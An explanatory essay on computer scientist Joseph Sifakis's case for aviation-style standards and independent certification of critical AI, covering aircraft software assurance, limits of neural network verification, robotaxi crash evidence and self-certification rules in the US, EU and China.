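# Joseph Sifakis on regulation, standards and certification for critical AI systems

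## The certification model Sifakis wants for critical AI

Joseph Sifakis, a Greek computer scientist based in France, argues that AI should face the same kind of safety regime as aircraft wherever its failure could kill or injure people. He wants technical standards that state what a product must satisfy and what evidence shows that it does. He also wants certification, in which an independent body examines that evidence and decides whether the system may enter use. He repeated this position in October 2026, at the launch of a Chinese robotaxi research project. 吴 (2026), in *图灵奖得主希发基思：警惕AI“要挟式”示强，AI闯祸必须对开发者追责*, reports that he called it unacceptable for the people who develop a system to also judge whether it is safe. He wants regulators to be independent of the companies and developers to answer for the harm their systems do, but he does not want to slow AI progress.

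Sifakis is best known for model checking, for which he shared the 2007 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson. In this method, a tool builds a finite model of the states a system can reach and the steps between them, then computes whether a required property holds throughout the model. Earlier methods relied on a person to find a proof, whereas model checking runs automatically. However, the number of states grows very fast, and Sifakis told Calude (2019), in *A.M. Turing Award Oral History Interview with Joseph Sifakis*, that his team's first tool could handle only 20,000 of them. In 1993 he founded the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble. One of its early partners was Aérospatiale, later part of Airbus, which wanted guarantees for fly-by-wire, where computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. His comparison of AI with a flight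 controller therefore draws on his own work. In the mid-1990s he came to think that verification (proof on a model) was not enough on its own to develop complex systems, and he moved to system design. Over the past ten years, according to the National Academy of Sciences, he has worked on autonomous systems, particularly self-driving cars.

### How authorities certify aircraft software

In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, John Rushby (2011), a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, describes all certification as scrutiny of an argument. The manufacturer claims that its product is safe and must support the claim with evidence. In some industries, the manufacturer writes out the whole argument in a document called a safety case. Aviation relies mostly on standards instead. The standard lists the evidence, but the committee that drafted it does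 not write down why that evidence is enough.

The manufacturer and the authority (in the United States the Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA) first agree on which regulations apply to the new aircraft and how the manufacturer will show that it complies. Engineers then assess what could happen if each of the aircraft's functions failed. A function can fail by stopping, working wrongly or doing something nobody intended, and the last two are often worse than the first. The worst effect determines the grade, which sets how rare the failure must be and which of five assurance levels applies to the software.

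| Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: no continued safe flight and landing | 10⁻⁹ | A | 66 |
| Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, crew may not cope | 10⁻⁷ | B | 65 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 57 |
| Minor | – | D | 28 |
| None | – | E | – |

The levels come from a guideline for airborne software. Its current edition is DO-178C, issued in 2012, but the counts in the table are from its predecessor, DO-178B. Each objective specifies a required result but leaves the method open. The developers need plans, documented requirements, reviews, tests, and records tracing every requirement to the code and tests. For some objectives, people outside the development team have to do the work.

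Take an autopilot. If it drops out in cruise with a clear warning, the pilots take over and little happens. If it pushes the nose down close to the ground, the crew may have no time to recover, and that is the case that counts for the grade. Rivera and Dietrich (2020), in *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems*, accordingly place autopilots in Level A, together with navigation and fly-by-wire systems. (Their example for Level E is the entertainment console.)

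With the grade set, the engineers first return to the design. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, so they might replicate the autopilot's computers, or add a simple monitor that raises an alarm when the autopilot breaks a safety limit, so that other systems ignore its commands. They then settle the software's requirements, and from then on they check whether the code meets them. At Level A the tests must reach a demanding standard of coverage, which measures how much of the relevant behaviour the tests exercise. For each decision in the code, the tests must show that every condition in it can change the outcome by itself. The engineers must derive these tests from the requirements but measure their coverage on the code. Besides making the testing thorough, this forces them to write detailed requirements and exposes code that no test can reach.

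Reviewers check the work at set stages during development. In the United States, many of them work for the manufacturer and have FAA approval to do these reviews. The FAA then certifies the complete aircraft or engine, never the autopilot's software alone, because it has learned from experience that many dangerous situations arise from interactions between systems that seemed separate in the design.

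Approval covers only the version of the software that was certified. Any change must be recertified before use, and Rivera and Dietrich say certification usually takes years and costs millions of dollars. They contrast this with cars, some of which receive new software every couple of weeks. Developers who wanted to fly machine-learning systems mostly planned to freeze one version, test it relentlessly and certify it, so each round of further learning would start the process again. Rivera and Dietrich regard the delay itself as a safety problem, because it also holds up fixes that would prevent accidents. By contrast, Sifakis and Harel (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, describe over-the-air updates to critical car software as a departure from standard engineering practice.

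The figure of 10⁻⁹ means one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. It applies to each separate way a system could fail catastrophically, not to the whole aircraft. Rushby shows how the figure may have been derived. Suppose that 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, about 10⁷ hours in total, and that each has 10 systems with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions per system, or 100 conditions in all. If none of these is to occur in the lifetime of the fleet, each can have a probability of only about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Older accident statistics give the same figure. There was roughly one serious accident per million hours, and system failures caused a tenth of these accidents, spread over the same 100 conditions. Modern fleets are much larger than the 100 aircraft assumed here, and regulators treat the number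 as an aid to engineering judgement. Testing alone could hardly confirm it, because a hundred aircraft flying day and night would need more than a thousand years to log a billion hours.

### How well the evidence explains the record

The safety assessment in this scheme uses failure rates, but the software objectives all concern correctness, and the higher levels only require more of them. It is unclear why meeting 66 objectives instead of 57 should make software fail ten thousand times less often.

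Rushby's answer, which builds on earlier work by Bev Littlewood and others, is to treat the objectives as evidence that the software is perfect, in the sense that it will never suffer a safety failure however long it runs. Nobody can be certain of that, but one can attach a probability to it, and then

P(software fails) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(it fails, if imperfect).

Nuclear regulators set the first factor, the chance that the software is imperfect, to 1. They then demand enough random testing to bring the second, the chance that imperfect software fails, below about 10⁻³. Aviation regulators instead assume that imperfect software will fail, so DO-178B would have to bring the chance of imperfection down to something like 10⁻⁹. Rushby is sceptical that it does. Software had played a part in one accident with serious injuries and in several lesser incidents, all on systems with far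 less than a billion hours of operation, so he thinks the real failure rate may be around 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. Manufacturers also test whole aircraft extensively, though they take no credit for this under DO-178B. If that testing accounts for a factor of 10⁻³, the standard itself contributes only about 10⁻⁴, which is far short of the official target, though Rushby admits that this estimate is rough.

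The safety record was nevertheless very good. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, Rushby wrote that no crash in passenger service had been ascribed to software error. In the MAX crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false sensor reading. They fit a pattern Rushby had already found in incident reports, where essentially all flight software failures came from flawed requirements and none from programming errors.

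He also lists reasons for the good record that have little to do with the text of the guideline. Investigators study every accident, and the lessons go into later standards. Airliners resemble one another and change in generations 10 or 20 years apart, slowly enough for committees to keep up. Few companies build their systems, and most of those have long experience and a culture of safety. He concludes that the approach seems to work rather well, but that "it is not known exactly how well it works, nor why."

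That finding is awkward for anyone who wants to apply this model to AI. The guideline is the easy part to copy, but a standard for AI would begin without decades of accident reports or slow product generations, in an industry with a very different culture. Sifakis also tends to describe the evidence behind aviation certification as firmer than Rushby does. He writes with Harel that independent agencies certify critical systems on conclusive evidence from models, whereas much of the evidence in Rushby's account consists of reviews, documents and tests. Engineers who used mathematical proof on aircraft software had trouble getting credit for it under DO-178B, which was one reason for the new edition.

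### From toasters to planes

In *AI*, the slides of a talk he gave in Vienna in November 2023, Sifakis (2023) treats aircraft as one instance of a general rule. He argues that for products ranging from toasters and toys to buildings, planes and cars, standards based on scientific and technical knowledge determine whether people can trust the product, and independent bodies under government oversight keep control. His American examples are the FAA, the Food and Drug Administration and the road safety agency NHTSA. Most software does not follow this rule. The exceptions are critical applications such as transport and nuclear power plants, but he thinks AI is ceasing to follow it even there.

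Sifakis made the same argument to Calude in 2019. He said that a toaster comes with a certificate that it will not kill you if you use it properly, so there is all the more reason to require one for a flight controller. The developer has to provide the evidence and a third party has to accept it. Sifakis compared this with mathematics, where other mathematicians have to read a proof of Fermat's theorem before it is accepted.

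This argument from consistency puts the burden of proof on those who want an exemption, though it doesn't show that certification would make AI safe. Sifakis (2025), in *How humans can control risks arising from AI*, says they usually argue that standards stifle innovation, and he names big technology companies and US authorities as advocates of this view. Rushby, who does not oppose standards, partly agrees, saying that they are slow to change and can hold back both new designs and new methods of assurance.

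The toaster is a weaker example than the plane, though. In the European Union, a toaster's maker checks it against published standards and declares that it conforms, without approval from any outside body. Standards apply to the whole range of products, but independent approval before sale is much less common, and the case for it has to rest on how much harm a failure can do.

Sifakis ties the strictness of certification to the potential for harm. In the 2025 article he writes that existing principles of risk management demand high reliability where the stakes are high, and that applying them strictly "would rightly exclude current AI systems from high-criticality applications." In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), he writes that safety-critical tasks need failure rates of about 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times looser than the aviation figure. He considers even that impossible at present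 with AI components, mainly because engineers have no model of a neural network's behaviour that they could use to prove anything about it. For now, his certification model therefore rules out AI for the most dangerous uses, and it could approve AI for them only if the technology or the methods of evaluation changed.

### Technology risk and anthropogenic risk

In the Vienna slides, Sifakis distinguishes technology risk from anthropogenic risk. Standards and certification apply to technology risk, which is the risk that a system fails to meet its technical requirements, above all those for safety (it withstands incidents that could lead it to harm people or its surroundings) and security (it resists unauthorised users). Anthropogenic risk is the risk that people misuse a technology, intentionally or not, and for this he wants laws on use.

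His example is the deepfake, a fabricated image or recording that passes for a real person. He doubts that developers can design a language model to meet a safety requirement that it never produce one. But a legislature can forbid people to use the model that way, even if the model is capable of it. He would prohibit deepfakes and impersonation as offences against human dignity, and have regulators weigh the risks of other uses of AI against their benefits.

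The line is harder to draw than the example suggests. In the 2026 paper, Sifakis treats a chatbot that explains how to make a bomb as a violation of a safety property, and so as a technical problem, but it is not obvious how this case differs from a model that produces a deepfake on request. He also discusses fraudsters who impersonate an executive to obtain a wire transfer. He writes that they are liable under the law, but that one may also ask why the system they used was not better secured. A single incident can therefore call for both legal and technical remedies, and the division is more useful for deciding who has to act than for classifying cases.

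It can also excuse designers too easily. The 2025 article adds a third category, systemic risks such as job displacement and the erosion of critical thinking, and lists mode confusion in automated driving as an example of human misuse. Mode confusion means that the person at the controls has lost track of what the automation is doing. Rushby, discussing the same problem in cockpits, says that it is often due to poor design choices rather than human fallibility, and that software certification at the time did not deal with it. If he is right, mode confusion belongs with technology risk, and certifiers should examine it before a product goes on sale. A regulator's choice between the two diagnoses matters a good deal for a car whose "Full Self-Driving" feature needs constant supervision by the driver, which is Sifakis's own example of marketing that overstates what the technology can do.

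## Why AI does not fit the model, and what evidence could replace proof

A certifier of aircraft software can trace each hazard to a written requirement, then to the code and the tests. In a neural network, the link between requirement and code is missing. Developers train the network on examples, which sets a huge number of numerical weights, and no single weight corresponds to anything an engineer specified. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for companies that would like to fly such networks (Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace), describe one consequence in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Test coverage of conventional code is informative because some code stays idle until a test reaches it. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can produce 100% coverage.

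### The limits of verification

Sifakis objects that model checking needs a mathematical model of the system. Harry Wu of the 21st Century Business Herald reported that Sifakis told a conference in Shanghai in October 2025 that nobody can extract such a model from a neural network, so nobody knows how to check an AI system against a rule like "never harm humans".

In one sense the model exists. According to the Vienna slides, the output of a feed-forward network, where signals pass through the layers in one direction, is a computable function of the inputs. Each node adds up its weighted inputs and applies a fixed function to the sum, so one can in principle compose all these steps into a single formula. Sifakis says this works only for small networks with simple node functions. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of nodes. For example, the ReLU, a common node function,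 outputs zero if the sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. That gives two cases per node, and up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations (about 10⁹⁰) for a network of 300 nodes.

Some tools can rule out most of those combinations without checking them. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used one called Reluplex to prove properties of 300-node networks designed for aircraft collision avoidance, and Sifakis and Harel call such results promising. The slides' statement that verification "cannot be applied to neural networks in the current state of knowledge" is therefore too strong for small networks. It is much closer to the truth for the vastly larger networks that interpret a car's camera images.

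Even with faster tools, engineers would still have to specify the property they want to prove. The collision-avoidance networks take a few numbers as input, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so an engineer can write down what the output should be for a given range. A camera network takes pixels, and nobody has a formula for the set of pixel patterns that show a pedestrian. Engineers can sometimes prove that small changes to a particular image leave the network's answer unchanged, but they can't prove that the answer was right. Sifakis mainly emphasizes the lack of a model, but a specification may well be harder to supply.

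### Open environments and changing software

Sifakis and Harel think that existing methods would fail for autonomous systems even without neural networks. Standards such as ISO 26262, for road vehicle safety, assume that engineers know the requirements from the start and can divide them among the components. Engineers then list the hazards and design a response to each. For driving, that list has no natural end, since many dangerous situations depend on what people or animals happen to do. One analysis that Sifakis and Harel cite has 176 types of hazard for automated driving. They also mention an autopilot that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light, a hazard few engineers would have listed.

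Vehicles that are each safe on their own can also fail as a group. If four cars arrive at a four-way stop and each obeys the right-of-way rule, all four may wait forever. For systems with an arbitrary number of components, some verification problems are undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every case. Sifakis and Harel conclude that formally verifying an entire autonomous system is not feasible.

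The other obstacle is the over-the-air update. Safety standards require guarantees at design time, but Sifakis objects in the slides that regularly updated software has "no end point" in its evolution. Retraining is especially awkward because it can change a network's behaviour on inputs unrelated to the fault the developers wanted to fix, whereas in conventional code they can often confine a change to one module. A workable standard would have to specify how much of the old evidence remains valid after an update, and Sifakis does not offer a rule for that.

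### What a valid test needs

Without proof, the certifier has to rely on tests, and the Vienna slides set out what a rigorous test method consists of. The system S turns an input x into an output y, so y = S(x). The property P(x, y) is a statement about inputs and outputs that is either true or false. An oracle, which may be a person, an instrument or a program, decides for each test whether P holds. Two functions then apply to whole sets of tests:

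- coverage(X), between 0 and 1, measures how far the test cases X explore the behaviour that matters for P.
- score(X, Y) measures how likely it is, given the outputs Y, that S satisfies P.

Sifakis adds a condition of reproducibility. For any two sets of tests,

coverage(X₁) = coverage(X₂) implies score(X₁, Y₁) ≈ score(X₂, Y₂).

Suppose the property is that a car always keeps a safe braking distance from the vehicle ahead. Each x is a driving scenario, y is what the car does in it, and the oracle is a program that measures the gap throughout. Coverage might be the share of all combinations of road type, weather and traffic that the scenarios include. Two laboratories each build a set of scenarios with coverage 0.8, but one gets a score of 0.99 and the other gets 0.7. The definition of coverage omits something that affects safety, perhaps a low sun, so neither score should be trusted much.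 Neural networks are prone to such differences in score because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that an observer cannot tell apart but that lead to different results.

The slides apply the scheme to several systems, of which four show the range.

| System | Property | Choice of tests | Oracle | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight controller | Safety properties, on a mathematical model | Coverage criteria from the model | Automated analysis of runs | Conclusive |
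| Population given a vaccine | Response to the treatment | Statistical design of clinical trials | Experts who analyse the data | Statistical |
| Self-driving system in simulation | Formal properties such as traffic rules | No established method | Automated check of each run | Statistical, with a question mark |
| ChatGPT | Relation between questions and answers | No established method | People with subjective criteria | None that is objective |

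"Conclusive" is too strong a word for the flight controller because, according to the same slides, testing can refute a safety property but never establish it. The vaccine is the more useful comparison, since nobody can derive its effect from a model of the human body either. Regulators accept the trial because they can use statistics to choose participants and judge how far the result generalizes. So the absence of a model does not by itself rule out certification. On this account, self-driving cars already have a good oracle, because a program can check whether a car ran a red light, but they lack a sampling theory for traffic situations.

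The 2023 verdict on chatbots is too sweeping. Conversation in general has no objective oracle, but a program can run the code a chatbot writes or check its arithmetic. Sifakis also considers a weaker kind of evidence for language models, the qualification exam. He expects them to pass final exams as well as students do, but doubts that a pass means as much. An examiner can assume that a student who answers a question correctly would also answer a slightly reworded version correctly, but can't assume this of a neural network.

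The scheme also covers only what is observable in inputs and outputs. In his 2026 paper, Sifakis argues that an agent's trustworthiness, unlike a traditional system's, involves more than properties of its behaviour. If so, even a perfect coverage function could not fully establish that an agent is trustworthy.

### What failure-free miles can show

Companies that develop self-driving cars often cite the distance their cars have driven as evidence of safety. If fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate r per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on r after n miles without a fatal crash, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

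With 100 million miles, the bound is 3 per 100 million. American drivers averaged about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, according to NHTSA. A car with a perfect record over that distance could therefore still be more than twice as deadly as the average driver. Lowering the bound to 1.2 takes 250 million miles without a fatal crash, or nearly 400 million with one.

By the same formula, demonstrating the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about 3 billion failure-free hours. But that figure is an odd target for a car, since the American road fatality rate, at an average of 30 miles per hour, is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 360 times higher. Even the looser 10⁻⁸ that Sifakis names for safety-critical tasks, read as a limit on fatal failures, would exclude a car thirty times safer than a human driver. Whether excluding it is sensible depends on what the car would replace, which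 an absolute failure rate does not take into account.

The formula also holds only if the car stays the same. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks. It drives 12 million miles on each version, and if nobody dies, the upper bound on the death rate is 25 per 100 million miles, about twenty times the human rate. The company can argue that most of the earlier miles still count, but that argument depends on an engineering judgement about the update, not on the miles alone.

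Simulation can supply billions of miles, but Sifakis and Harel call it indefensible to treat a low risk per simulated mile as a near guarantee of safety, because some simulated miles test far more than others and nobody has explained how simulated miles relate to real ones. Sifakis similarly told 吴 in October 2026 that a large simulated mileage means little unless one knows which scenarios, weather conditions and system configurations it covered, and that the industry has no adequate theory of which dangerous scenarios a test must include.

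### The crash record of robotaxis

Real crashes are better evidence than simulated miles, and because injuries are more common than deaths, they can be compared much sooner. In a study published in 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo compared crashes over 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven without a human driver, up to January 2025, with a benchmark for human drivers that they built from police crash data for the same cities. The robotaxis had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%) and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo's later figures, which cover 127 million miles up to September 2025, show about 90% fewer serious crashes.

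Waymo's employees did the analysis, and the comparison is observational. It compares new, well-maintained cars in a limited service area with all human driving in the area, including drunk driving. Still, an 85% gap is hard to explain by these differences alone.

This record is closer to the vaccine trial than Sifakis's table suggests. It has an objective outcome and a comparison group, though no random assignment. It also avoids part of the coverage problem, because a taxi on ordinary trips meets situations about as often as they really occur, so nobody has to decide in advance which ones matter. But the result holds only for the streets driven and the software versions used. Sifakis likewise told 吴 that whether a car can operate in a limited area and whether it can operate safely anywhere are separate questions. He also complained of cars obstructing police cars and ambulances, which mostly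 doesn't show up in crash statistics. Even if there had been no deaths, 127 million miles would only put an upper bound of 2.4 per 100 million miles on the death rate.

The bigger limitation for a certifier is that crash records exist only once the cars are on the road, and certification is supposed to come first. These records are good grounds for letting a fleet expand, but the first approval needs other evidence.

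### Hybrid design and runtime assurance

Sifakis proposes designing the system so that less depends on the neural network. He and Harel see two approaches in use. Conventional model-based engineering gives guarantees but cannot cope with the complexity of the road. End-to-end machine learning, in which one trained network maps sensor data directly to actions, copes better but gives no guarantees. A hybrid design uses neural networks for perception and conventional software for decisions. Engineers can then prove, for example, that the collision-avoidance software keeps the vehicle a safe distance from every obstacle, provided that the neural networks detect the obstacles correctly.

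Sifakis and Harel call this relative verification, and they admit that someone would first have to define correctness for the AI part, presumably in terms of probability. The verification also depends on the AI part being correct. If the network misses a pedestrian, the decision software can meet its specification and the car will still hit them.

Runtime assurance handles failures while the system is operating. An untrusted component, such as a neural network that steers a vehicle, runs as usual while a trusted monitor checks its output against a few essential properties. If the output violates one of them, the monitor triggers a switch to a simpler trusted controller, which keeps the vehicle safe and provides a minimal service. Control returns to the untrusted component once it has recovered. An older scheme called Simplex instead puts the system into a safe state and shuts it down.

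This design is attractive because nobody has to verify the network. But the monitor must detect trouble early enough for the backup to act, so its designers need a good understanding of the vehicle's physics. The monitor also needs reliable information. An aircraft's monitor can use airspeed and altitude from conventional instruments, but a car's monitor needs data on where pedestrians are. If that data comes from the same neural network, the monitor will share the network's mistakes. Separate sensors such as radar help, though they cannot identify everything a camera can.

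Aviation researchers have not found runtime assurance sufficient either. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, assessed it and still called for new AI-specific standards. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a literature review which found that formal verification, runtime monitoring and restrictions on a system's architecture each meet only some certification objectives, and that no single method is enough at every level of criticality.

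### Scenario tests of four autopilots

Sifakis and Harel see no alternative to simulation and testing for the system as a whole. In their set-up, a simulator runs the vehicles on a map, a scenario generator steers them towards risky or untested situations, and a monitor checks every run against formal properties such as traffic rules. To limit the number of tests, they suggest grouping scenarios that should give the same verdict and running one from each group.

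In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Sifakis and three co-authors tried a version of this on Apollo, Autoware and the autopilots of two driving simulators, Carla and LGSVL. They broke long drives down into simple situations in which the car must either wait or go ahead and clear an obstacle or a conflict with other traffic. They used the car's braking and acceleration to calculate starting positions and speeds that only just allowed a safe choice. A car that passes such a test should also pass the easier ones, so a few critical cases can replace many tests.

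All four autopilots showed major defects, including collisions, software failures and violations of traffic rules. According to the paper, random simulation would have had difficulty finding these defects because they depend on finely tuned positions and speeds. This supports Sifakis's complaint about simulated mileage, since a simulator could run for a very long time without hitting the combinations that his team calculated.

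The tests do not show how often such situations arise on real roads, and Waymo does not use these open systems to carry passengers. The method also saves test cases by assuming that a system that handles the hard case will handle the easier one. That is plausible for conventional decision software, but a neural network can fail on the easier case for no apparent reason. Sifakis also told 吴 that manoeuvres that are safe individually may not be safe in sequence, and a method that breaks journeys into simple situations does not rule this out.

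Sifakis and Harel do not claim that all this would give people the confidence they have in aircraft. They write that rigorous development will probably not achieve 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for autonomous systems, and that "we should probably limit our ambitions for total autonomy" and divide the work between people and machines. But in the same article they call it "a very risky idea" to have a human supervise a car's autopilot, because the person may have neither the time nor the information to take over. Their other suggestion, restricting where the vehicles operate, fits the evidence better. A restricted area presents fewer kinds of situation, makes perception easier, and allows the operator to add sensors along the road. Robotaxis have built up their record in such areas.

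### Where aviation has drawn the line

A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been working since 2019 on a machine-learning standard for aviation, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for a meeting with the FAA, the draft covers only supervised learning, in which developers train the model on examples with known answers. The model must not continue learning in service. The draft stops at Level C, so developers cannot use it for any function whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The committee has left reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, for a second edition.

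Even this limited standard is late. A first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish it in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

The draft mostly regulates how developers collect data, train the model and check the result. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is uneasy about this emphasis on process and wants more evidence about the trained model. Applicants would have to show the model's expected error, the statistical confidence in its output and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. They would also have to show that the data cover the whole range of valid inputs. These requirements closely resemble Sifakis's score and coverage functions. The FAA has already agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for one small neural network, which recommends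 a cruising altitude. The network performs a Level D function, and the pilot can ignore its advice.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, for systems that assist people or work with them. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the agency had yet to respond to the public comments in September 2026, and that a second proposal will adapt the rules to particular parts of aviation. EASA is moving faster on guidance, with a draft (EASA, 2026) that adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", including operations with no human user present. It was open for comment until 12 August. Covering such uses in draft guidance does not mean EASA is close to approving them. Its stated policy has been to accept no machine learning at Levels A or B at first, much the same exclusion that Sifakis wants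 for critical AI in general. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the committee behind the new standard has not yet agreed even on initial guidance for those two levels.

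## The case against self-certification, and the role of public authorities

Aviation authorities can keep machine learning out of the most critical functions because no airliner may carry passengers without their approval. In many other fields, nobody outside the company developing an AI system has that power over it. Sifakis has objected to this lack of outside control since at least 2019, in increasingly strong terms.

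### From stopgap to "unacceptable"

Sifakis lectured at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum on 24 September 2019. According to SciLogs' *Can We Trust Autonomous Systems*, he listed ways that makers of autonomous vehicles depart from practice in aerospace and rail. One was that public authorities allow self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its own product meets the requirements. He was criticising a single industry, and he did not demand that the practice stop.

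Sifakis and Harel are more explicit in the 2023 paper, though they do accept the trend towards self-certification as "a temporary stopgap measure", but not as a lasting way to make systems trustworthy. New standards, they say, will depend on technical progress and on whether authorities are willing to exercise effective control. On this view, a company could deploy its system in the meantime. Sifakis is less patient in his Vienna slides of November 2023, where he complains of "permissive policies" in the United States and ends the sentence with an exclamation mark.

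By June 2025 Sifakis had dropped the concession. AsianFin's *Turing Award Winner Joseph Sifakis Warns Against Myth of Intelligence* (2025), which mostly paraphrases him, reports that he considers self-certification fundamentally flawed when lives are at risk, and that he wants AI kept out of critical fields such as healthcare and transport until there are internationally accepted safety standards. His strongest word on self-certification so far is "unacceptable", which he used in October 2026.

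So he has changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, about what should happen while there are no standards. In 2023 he thought self-certification could fill the gap, but since 2025 he has held that the system must wait for standards. The format may explain some of this, since people are usually more guarded in a co-written journal article than in an interview. The rest of his position has hardly changed. He wants standards and an outside body to apply them, but he doesn't want to exclude developers from the process. As 吴 summarises him, the decision cannot be left *entirely* to them, which fits his older view that the developer supplies the evidence and a third party accepts or rejects it.

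### Why the developer should not be the judge

Sifakis seems to find the conflict of interest too obvious to need much argument, but a figure he gave Camblong in *The Man Who Proved Systems Could Be Trusted* suggests how large it is. He said that making a system ten times more reliable can multiply its cost by a thousand. At that rate, a company that settles for a tenth of the target reliability avoids 99.9% of the cost. The figure is only a rule of thumb, but the temptation would still be strong if costs rose much more slowly.

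Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, made the same point to the US Congress in July 2023. In *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (Koopman, 2023), he said that self-driving companies had significant incentives to cut corners and that regulations placed no meaningful limits on them. Ten weeks later, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, saying it had misrepresented safety information. In 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false report with federal investigators.

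Companies sometimes pay for reliability without a regulator. Sifakis gives the example of Intel, which found a flaw in its Pentium processor in 1994. With its reputation and a lot of money at stake, Intel invested heavily in the first industrial-scale tools for model checking. But once the numbers that triggered the flaw became public, any owner could confirm it with a single division.

Sifakis's second reason is that robotaxi passengers have no such check. He told 吴 that ordinary consumers can hardly judge from daily experience whether a robotaxi is safe. Suppose one model had a death rate of 12 per 100 million miles, ten times the American average. Someone who rode it five miles a day for a year would have about a 0.02% chance of being in a fatal crash, so nearly all its regular customers would call it safe.

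The same ignorance weakens voluntary certificates. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification, concedes that many buyers decide on price, convenience, speed or brand. It therefore recommends that procurement, investment and regulation take certificates into account. For critical systems, the simplest way to do that is to make the certificate a condition of use.

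His third reason is the loss of accountable operators. Sifakis and Harel worry about the mass replacement of people who can answer for critical decisions, not about computers plotting to take over. Li, Zheng and Cheng (2025), in *Dialogue with Turing Award winner*, report a similar warning about handing judgement to AI. A pilot or driver who causes a death can lose a licence or go to prison, and software can't. This is a good argument for making developers liable, but a weaker one for independent certification, because a legislature could impose liability without requiring approval beforehand.

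### What American law requires

In the Vienna slides, Sifakis says that US authorities accept self-certification for autonomous cars and medical devices. The claim is correct for cars but mostly wrong for medical devices.

Under a 1966 law, the manufacturer certifies that each car meets the federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve models before sale. It tests some of the cars on the market, investigates defects and can order recalls. The same rules apply to self-driving cars, but the standards cover things like brakes, lights and crash protection. Axios' *The case for certifying AVs before they take to the road* (2019) pointed out that there were no performance standards against which a maker could self-certify an autonomous vehicle. Going into 2026, there was still no federal standard for how well such a car must drive, and nobody certified its driving at the federal level.

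The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices by risk. Most low-risk devices, such as bandages, reach the market without review. For most medium-risk devices, the maker must first show the FDA that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. High-risk devices, such as pacemakers, need approval based on evidence that they are safe and effective. Most AI devices have come through the equivalence route, whose weakness is that the older device may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still older one. But this is not self-certification, because a public authority examines the evidence and can refuse. In AsianFin's paraphrase, Sifakis groups medical devices with aircraft as products that are certified.

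The FDA has also partly solved the problem of updates. A maker can submit a plan that specifies the software changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new application.

### Who approves a self-driving car

American states partly make up for the lack of federal approval. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial deployment, and a second agency licenses paid rides. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires state authorisation for driverless commercial vehicles, but a company obtains it largely by stating that its vehicles can obey traffic law and stop safely if the system fails. Federal rules are stricter for vehicles that depart from federal standards, for instance because they have no steering wheel. These vehicles need an exemption, which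 normally covers at most 2,500 a year.

The European Union comes closer to what Sifakis wants. A 2022 regulation requires a national authority to approve an automated driving system before sale. Assessors examine the maker's safety analysis, audit how it manages safety and test the vehicle. The regulation initially set a limit of 1,500 vehicles per type per year. Outside approval does not guarantee compliance, however. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software recognised the test and cut emissions only then.

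China also requires government approval of car models. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved the first two models that may drive themselves, but only on specified roads in Beijing and Chongqing and with a person ready to take over. Robotaxis operate under permits from individual cities.

In January 2026, a UN working party agreed draft rules for automated driving, with one version for countries that approve vehicles before sale and another for countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Both versions include a written safety case. The two groups of countries may therefore come to share a standard but still disagree about who should apply it.

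The best evidence that robotaxis can be safer than human drivers comes from the United States, the only one of the three without national approval. This is awkward for Sifakis, since stricter authorities can now use that evidence, but someone first had to produce it on public roads. However, Cruise operated under the same federal rules, and a state permit gave California the power to stop it.

### Liability instead of a slowdown

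In the October 2026 interview, Sifakis demands that nobody use an unsafe system, and that developers and manufacturers be held responsible for any harm. They should not avoid responsibility by saying that the system acted on its own or was too clever to predict. He gives the example of a cyberattack, where the courts can hold a person responsible for carrying it out. He does not want that responsibility to disappear when an AI agent carries out the attack instead.

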